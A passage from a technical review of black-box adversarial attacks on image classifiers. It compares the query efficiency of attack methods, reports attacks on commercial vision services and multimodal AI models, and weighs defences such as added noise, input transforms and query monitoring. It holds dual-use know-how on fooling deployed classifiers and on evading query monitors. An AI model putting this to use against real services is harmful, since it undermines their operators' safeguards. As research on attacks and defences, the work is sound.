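| ZO-signSGD | Averages random directions | 421 (186) | 596 (255) | 2,235 (1,056) | 3,124 (1,546) |
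| Bandits | Reuses earlier gradients | 156 (63) | 540 (248) | 1,098 (632) | 3,098 (1,356) |
| SimBA | Keeps or rejects single changes | – | 427 (185) | – | 2,988 (865) |
| Square Attack | Keeps or rejects patches | 79 (26) | 586 (185) | 605 (389) | 3,123 (992) |
| PPBA | Random search over smooth patterns | 65 (16) | 323 (122) | 490 (267) | 2,076 (711) |
| P-RGF | Samples around a surrogate's gradient | 244 (1) | 412 (232) | – | – |
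| Subspace Attack | Takes its directions from surrogates | 514 (298) | 760 (532) | – | – |
| MCG | Generates a start, then searches | 38 (1) | – | 158 (64) | – |

Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 97% of images, except in the targeted L2 test, where success rates ranged from 83% for SimBA to 93% for PPBA.

Under the L-infinity limit, Square Attack needed a fifth as many queries as NES for untargeted attacks and a quarter as many for targeted ones. Under L2, it was only 14% more efficient in untargeted attacks and slightly less efficient in targeted ones. SimBA needed 38% fewer queries than NES in the untargeted L2 test, but in the targeted test both averaged the same number of queries and SimBA failed more often. These results support the idea that random search benefits mainly from the large steps that an L-infinity limit permits.

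The choice of patterns also affects how many queries an attack needs. The Parsimonious attack also changes every coordinate by the full permitted amount, but it averaged 380 queries in the untargeted test, almost as many as NES. In all four tests, PPBA, which searches only smooth patterns, needed the fewest queries of all the attacks that don't use a surrogate. An attacker can therefore get most of the improvement over NES without a surrogate network.

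The CIFAR-10 figures only partly support the benchmark's conclusion about surrogates. MCG clearly outperformed every other attack. In the targeted test, it used Square Attack for the search and needed an average of 158 queries, compared with 605 for Square Attack without a surrogate, although the count excludes the work of training MCG's generator. P-RGF had a median of 1 query in the L-infinity test, so it succeeded on the first query for at least half of the images and was effectively a transfer attack on those. The remaining images needed so many queries that its average was three times that of Square Attack. Subspace Attack, which also uses surrogates, needed more queries than NES in both untargeted tests.

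Surrogates may also help less outside such tests. *TransferBench* (2025) argues that evaluations of attacks with several surrogates have been systematically too optimistic, because they ignored how the choice of surrogates affects results, how attacks perform on robust targets, and whether the queries were needed. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of transfer between architectures, the surrogates and targets were trained on the same data. An attacker targeting a private system may not have that data.

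### The same contest with labels only

Random search outperforms gradient estimation by even more when the target returns only labels. These are the average numbers of queries and success rates for untargeted attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | L-infinity, average queries | L-infinity, success | L2, average queries | L2, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | – | – | 2,103 | 5% |
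| Distance-to-boundary attack | 2,100 | 77% | 1,688 | 76% |
| Sign-OPT | 1,803 | 96% | 1,367 | 100% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,906 | 91% | 2,692 | 90% |
| RayS | 512 | 100% | – | – |
| Sign Flip | 203 | 100% | – | – |
| CISA (uses a surrogate) | 1,033 | 100% | 256 | 100% |

Sign Flip starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, then repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and reverses the sign of some of its coordinates, chosen at random. It needed about half as many queries as NES on the same network, although NES had access to all the scores. It also needed a fifth as many as CISA, the surrogate-assisted attack that Zheng and colleagues ranked first among label-only attacks on ImageNet. Under L2, CISA was the most efficient.

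### How query counts mislead

The results for NES on Inception-v3 depend heavily on the set-up. For untargeted L2 attacks capped at 10,000 queries, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry reported an average of 2,938 queries and a failure rate of 34.4%, while Cheng, Dong and colleagues reported an average of 1,718 queries and a failure rate of 4.5%.

Both averages leave out the failures. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become about 5,370 and 2,090, and the ratio between them grows from 1.7 to 2.6. The distortion limit is probably the main reason for the gap. Cheng, Dong and colleagues allowed an L2 distortion of 16.4, while Ilyas and colleagues described 4.0 as typical for a whole perturbation.

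Untargeted NES failed on 22.2%, 13.2% and 12.5% of images in three papers' tests on this network, even though all three used the same cap and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The differences must come from the settings, the code or the choice of images, so an attack that fails half as often as NES in one of these papers might be no better than NES in another.

BlackboxBench may have the same problem on ImageNet. When Zheng and colleagues varied the L-infinity limit, NES succeeded on only 79% of images at the loosest setting, 32/255, while every other score-based attack reached 100%. In Wang's tests, NES had succeeded on 91% of images on ResNet-50 and 87% on Inception-v3 with a tighter limit of 0.05 (about 13/255). Zheng and colleagues used each attack's published settings where these existed, and settings chosen for one limit may not suit another, so their ImageNet results probably understate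 NES's performance. At the tightest limit, 1/255, MCG and Square Attack tied for the highest success rate, 31%, although Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate.

Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can make a harder target look easier. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, ZO-signSGD averaged 596 queries on the ordinary ResNet-50, where it succeeded on 99.5% of images, and 400 on a network trained with adversarial examples, where it succeeded on 17%. The lower average describes only the few images that were easy to attack. If each failed attack counts as using the full query budget, the averages are about 640 and 8,350.

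The query cap has a similar effect. With a cap of 10,000, the targeted NES attack that took a median of 11,550 queries would fail on more than half of the images, yet its average query count over successful attacks would be below 10,000. Zheng and colleagues raised their cap to 100,000 for targeted attacks because most methods would otherwise have failed on every image.

Comparing the L2 and L-infinity columns of a benchmark is also risky. On a 224 × 224 image, an L-infinity limit of 0.03 allows an L2 distortion of up to 11.6. BlackboxBench's L2 limit on ImageNet is only 3, which makes success much harder for its L2 attacks. Cheng, Dong and colleagues allowed 12.3 on images of that size, about four times BlackboxBench's limit.

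Suya and colleagues found that some papers give their own attack more information than the attacks it is compared with. In one case, a new attack's claimed advantage over a baseline disappeared when the researchers gave the baseline surrogate models. The same concern applies to any comparison between P-RGF and NES, which can show that a surrogate is useful but not that P-RGF is the best way to use one.

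Mahmood and Rathbun tried to address mismatched set-ups without rerunning the attacks. They collected published results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and listed the assumptions behind each success rate, so that readers can see which rates are comparable. This prevents some invalid comparisons but cannot correct for a poorly tuned baseline.

The choice of images matters little in a large test. Zheng and colleagues repeated their ImageNet attacks on five random sets of 1,000 photographs, and the averages and rankings barely changed. But results for individual photographs varied widely, and some photographs resisted every attack. Tu and colleagues used 50 photographs to test AutoZOOM. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it would be about 4.5 times as large with 50 photographs as with 1,000.

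### Newer networks and larger images

Most of these papers attack networks that are now old. BlackboxBench adds two newer designs on ImageNet: ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Zheng and colleagues measured difficulty as the average number of queries divided by the success rate. By this measure, the two newer networks were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most attacks. Inception-v3 was about as hard as the newer networks for some attacks, including Bandits and Sign-OPT, so the older results on Inception-v3 may be a better guide to modern networks than those on ResNet-50.

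The measure understates the differences because it is calculated as if failed attacks used no more queries than successful ones. For ZO-signSGD on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it gives about 2,300 queries per success. If every failure uses the full budget, the real figure is about 48,500.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the newer networks are harder to attack because their classes occupy larger, less fragmented regions, so an image must be altered more before its label changes. Their evidence comes from two-dimensional slices through the space of images, each passing through three photographs. These slices can show only a tiny part of that space. The newer networks were no safer than the old ones against white-box attacks, so their advantage is that nearby images they misclassify are harder to find by querying.

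Zheng and colleagues also resized the ImageNet photographs to between 32 and 400 pixels a side, and found that attacks succeeded less often on the smaller images. The L-infinity limit can reconcile this result with the theory that query counts grow with the dimension. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so a larger image allows a larger total change. For a gradient of a given length, the maximum progress from a signed step grows with √d, while the accuracy of an estimate from q random directions falls as 1/√d. These effects cancel, so the progress from each step does not depend on the dimension.

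Resizing also changes the gradient and the amount of detail in the image, so the experiment does not isolate this effect. But the calculation helps explain how NES can attack all 268,203 coordinates of an Inception-v3 input with a few thousand queries.

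## Defended models and commercial services

In most of the tests so far, the attacker ran the target classifier on their own computer, where it returned exact scores for every class and queries were free. Companies that sell image labelling charge for queries, limit how fast customers can send them, and return only some of the scores. Some classifiers have defences that alter each image before classifying it or are designed to detect attacks.

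### Tests on Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision is a paid service that labels images. It is harder to attack than an ImageNet network because Google doesn't publish the full list of labels, the number of labels varies from image to image, and the scores don't add up to one. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues made the service label a photograph of skiers as "dog", using the version of NES that starts from a picture of the target class. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels, twice the limit in their laboratory tests. They attacked only this one image and don't say how many queries it took.

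Brunner and colleagues attacked two images with their biased Boundary Attack, which ignored the scores. The first image showed a person, and the attack succeeded once the top label contained the word "bear" and no label mentioned a person, a face or skin. This took 346 queries. The second attack removed "pedestrian" and related labels from a street scene after 1,000 queries. Neither attack had to meet a fixed distortion limit, and the changes to both images were visible. With a limit, the same attack had succeeded on only 4% of ImageNet images after 500 queries, so the loose criteria probably explain much of the low query count.

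In the largest of the three tests, Guo and colleagues used SimBA to attack 50 random images. They counted an attack as successful if it removed all three of the service's original top labels. SimBA succeeded on 70% of the images within 5,000 queries. A label-only attack that searches smooth patterns succeeded on 25%, but it had less information and also had to meet a distortion limit.

These samples are small. One or two successes show that an attack is possible but provide very little evidence of how often it works. An attack that works on only 5% of images could still succeed on a single random image, and researchers may not choose their demonstration images at random. Even SimBA's 35 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 81%.

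More recent tests suggest that prior knowledge helps on commercial services too. *DP-TRAE* (2025) starts with a perturbation made on a surrogate, then refines it with queries. It changed the top three labels on 92% of 50 images sent to Baidu's service, many of them without using all its queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports label-only attacks on Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga that took 10 to 20 queries, while ADBA took tens or hundreds.

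The largest sample comes from *StyLess* (2023), a pure transfer attack that changed Google's top label on 85.2% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. However, Brunner and colleagues point out that Google has many nearly redundant labels, so the new label may describe the image just as well as the old one.

### What the queries cost

In 2018, Clarifai, another image-labelling company, charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. At that price, the average targeted ImageNet attack would cost about $26 with AutoZOOM-AE (13,525 queries) and about $5,300 with ZOO.

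Prices have fallen only a little since then. Clarifai lists classification with a ready-made image model at $1.20 per 1,000 requests, half the 2018 price. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists the first 1,000 label requests each month as free and further requests, up to five million, at $1.50 per 1,000, the same rate Guo and colleagues reported in 2019. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* costs $1.00 per 1,000 images for the first million each month and $0.80 after that. Oracle's *AI Vision Pricing* lists a rate of $0.25 per 1,000.

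The table shows how much each attack would cost, based on query counts from laboratory experiments, and how long it would take at Google Cloud's default limit of 1,800 label requests per minute. Customers can ask Google to raise this limit.

| Attack on ImageNet | Queries | Clarifai, 2018 | Google | Amazon | Time at Google's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF on the pixel grid, untargeted | 649 | free | free | $0.65 | under a minute |
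| SimBA, targeted | 7,899 | $13 | $10 | $8 | 4 minutes |
| NES, targeted | 11,550 | $22 | $16 | $12 | 6 minutes |
| AutoZOOM-AE, targeted | 13,525 | $26 | $19 | $14 | 8 minutes |
| NES, top label and score only | 49,624 | $113 | $73 | $50 | 28 minutes |
| ZOO, targeted | 2,226,405 | $5,337 | $3,338 | $1,981 | 21 hours |
| NES, label only | 2,700,000 | $6,474 | $4,049 | $2,360 | 25 hours |

These costs are calculated as if a commercial service were no harder to attack than a laboratory network, which is optimistic. The query counts for AutoZOOM and ZOO also include only the queries up to the first success. Even so, the price would not deter someone who needs only one adversarial image.

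Researchers pay much more because they need to test many images. Running AutoZOOM on 1,000 images would take about 13.5 million queries and cost roughly $16,000 at Google's prices. Guo and colleagues tested only one rival attack on the service because others could have cost up to $150 per image. A transfer attack needs one query for each finished image, so testing 1,000 images costs almost nothing. This difference in cost probably explains why the evidence on commercial services is much better for transfer attacks than for attacks that sample directions.

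Rate limits matter more on some services than on Google's. Clarifai's pay-as-you-go plan allows 100 requests per second but only 100,000 a month, enough for seven average AutoZOOM attacks. At that monthly limit, one average ZOO attack would take 23 months. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists a limit of 20 requests per minute on the free tier of Microsoft's face service. The queries for an average AutoZOOM attack would take 11 hours at that rate, or 23 minutes on the paid tier, which allows ten requests per second.

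Many services still return scores. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* gives a confidence score with each label, and *PuriDefense* (2024) reports the same for Google. However, a label missing from the returned list has no score, so a targeted AutoZOOM attack would have nothing to measure until the target label appeared.

General-purpose AI models that accept images cost about as much per query as these services. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) puts the cost of 121 queries at $0.15 for GPT-5 and $0.21 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, or between $1.27 and $1.76 per 1,000. With up to 241 queries per image, an existing query-based attack succeeded on at most 2% of images. The paper's own attack used 61 queries to find which parts of the image mattered to the model, and succeeded on 59% to 90% of images. Most attacks that sample random directions need more than a few hundred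 queries, so the existing attack's low success rate does not show that such attacks would fail with more queries.

### Rounded scores and short probes

An attack that uses shorter probes has to measure smaller differences in scores, which a small error in the scores can hide completely.

*STBA* (2024) lists Baidu's scores to a hundredth of a percentage point, such as 77.67% for "building". Suppose a classifier rounds its scores this way, to the nearest 0.0001, and the score for the target class changes by 1 per unit of L2 distance in the steepest direction. On Inception-v3, the scores for the two images in a NES probe would typically differ by about 0.002, or 20 rounding steps. The two scores in an AutoZOOM probe would differ by less than 0.000001, or under a hundredth of a step.

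Almost every AutoZOOM probe would therefore return the same score as the current image, and the measured slope would be zero. Occasionally a probe would push the score across a rounding threshold, and the slope would appear more than a hundred times too steep. In ZOO's bagel example, "grand piano" starts with a score of 0.0006%, which the service would round to zero, and zero has no logarithm.

The attacker can use longer probes, but then the curvature of the loss causes larger errors. If each returned loss is off by about s, the error in the slope is roughly

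√2 · s/β + Lβ/2,

where L is again the largest rate at which the gradient changes. This is smallest when β is about 1.7√(s/L). The best probe length therefore depends on how accurate the scores are and how sharply the loss curves, whereas AutoZOOM sets β = 1/d from the number of dimensions alone. That setting works on a laboratory network with nearly exact scores but would be a poor choice for most commercial services.

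### Adding noise on purpose

A defender can exploit the same weakness. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every submitted image before classifying it. If ν is the typical size of the noise in each coordinate and G is the gradient, the difference that NES measures on a locally linear loss becomes

2β(G · u) + νG · (v₁ − v₂),

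where u is the attacker's Gaussian direction and v₁ and v₂ are the defender's noise for the two queries. The first term has a typical size of 2β‖G‖ and the second √2 · ν‖G‖, so the outcome depends on the ratio ν/β. The noise multiplies the estimate's typical cosine with the gradient by

1/√(1 + ν²/2β²).

When ν = β, the estimate keeps 82% of its cosine, and the attacker can make up the loss by measuring 50% more directions. When ν is 20 times β, the estimate keeps only 7%, and the attacker needs about 200 times as many directions to make up the loss.

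Qin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming linearity. They prove an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs, and this bound grows with the square of ν/β + 0.71. But a higher upper bound doesn't prove that attacks become harder, so the experiments are better evidence that the defence works.

In those experiments, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when ν and β were both 0.01, consistent with the linear calculation. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overestimated the protection from small amounts of noise because they did not consider attackers who use longer probes. But on ImageNet, lengthening the probes by raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

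The next table shows failure rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Qin and colleagues tuned each attack's probe or step size and how many times it repeated each query to give the attacker the best result.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | NES failures | Bandits failures | Square Attack failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
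| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Noise alone lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points, much less than adversarial training (training the network on adversarial examples). But it gives little protection against Square Attack. That attack makes large changes and uses only whether the loss went up or down, so moderate noise gives it a wrong reading less often.

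Repeating each query and averaging the answers to reduce noise barely helps NES. With β = 0.001, ν = 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten repeats changed NES's failure rate from 76.2% to 78.1% on ImageNet and from 48.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10. The linear calculation predicts almost no difference, because the attacker measures each slope more accurately but measures only a tenth as many. Averaging helped Square Attack much more, reducing its failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%, presumably because it kept fewer bad changes and rejected fewer good ones.

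The tests did not include AutoZOOM. With AutoZOOM's published probe length and ν = 0.02, the defender's noise would change the loss roughly 45,000 times as much as a typical probe on the small grid, so AutoZOOM's gradient estimates would be almost pure noise. An attacker would have to use much longer probes, and it is unknown how well AutoZOOM would then work.

### Compressed, resized and denoised images

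Other defences transform the image before classifying it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested P-RGF, which samples around a surrogate's gradient, against JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and a denoiser (a network trained to remove perturbations). They allowed 10,000 queries per image and used the same L2 limit as on undefended networks. The table gives success rates.

| Attack | No defence (Inception-v3) | JPEG compression | Random resizing and padding | Denoiser |
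|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5% | 47.3% | 23.2% | 48.0% |
| Uniform RGF | 97.7% | 41.5% | 19.5% | 50.3% |
| P-RGF | 98.1% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| Uniform RGF on the pixel grid | 99.1% | 70.4% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| P-RGF on the pixel grid | 99.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 89.6% |

Prior knowledge from a surrogate model helps much more on defended networks than on undefended ones. It raised uniform RGF's success rate by less than half a percentage point without a defence, but from 19.5% to 60.4% under random resizing and padding. When the surrogate's gradient is good enough, P-RGF uses it without measuring any random directions, so the defence's randomness has less effect on the estimate.

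Overall, the pixel grid helped at least as much as the surrogate. Against the denoiser, the grid raised uniform RGF's success rate by 33 percentage points, while the surrogate raised it by only one. JPEG compression and denoising mainly remove fine detail, so smooth changes are more likely to survive.

These results may exaggerate the value of priors because Cheng, Dong and colleagues used the same short probes as in their tests on undefended models, about a fortieth of a brightness level per coordinate. Uniform RGF might have performed better against the defences with longer probes.

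Entrants in an open competition at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference attacked the five strongest defended models with 1,000 queries per image, on photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. In Brunner and colleagues' targeted attacks, the unbiased Boundary Attack reached a median L2 distortion of 20.2. Smooth noise reduced it to 15.1, and adding surrogate gradients reduced it to 9.5. One of their two surrogates had been adversarially trained, which may explain why surrogates helped more here than in their ImageNet test. Their attack took second place in the targeted track.

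### Watching for similar queries

Noise and image transformations affect honest customers as well as attackers. Another type of defence leaves the answers unchanged and monitors the queries. The service records past images, or compact fingerprints of them, and compares each new image with the record. Attacks such as NES submit thousands of nearly identical images, which most customers have little reason to do, so the service can flag or block an account that sends too many.

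Qin and colleagues note that monitoring takes a lot of storage and computation because the service must keep and search a long history of queries. The service also has to decide how similar two images must be to count as suspicious. Video frames can look almost identical, so a strict rule may flag honest customers, while a looser one may miss attacks.

A 2023 paper cited in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) states in its title that defences that monitor queries are "not yet secure against black-box attacks". *Query Provenance Analysis* proposes a newer defence based on the history of queries, which it presents as efficient and robust. Given that record, a service would be unwise to rely on monitoring alone. Monitoring also does not protect against pure transfer attacks, which can succeed with a single submitted image.
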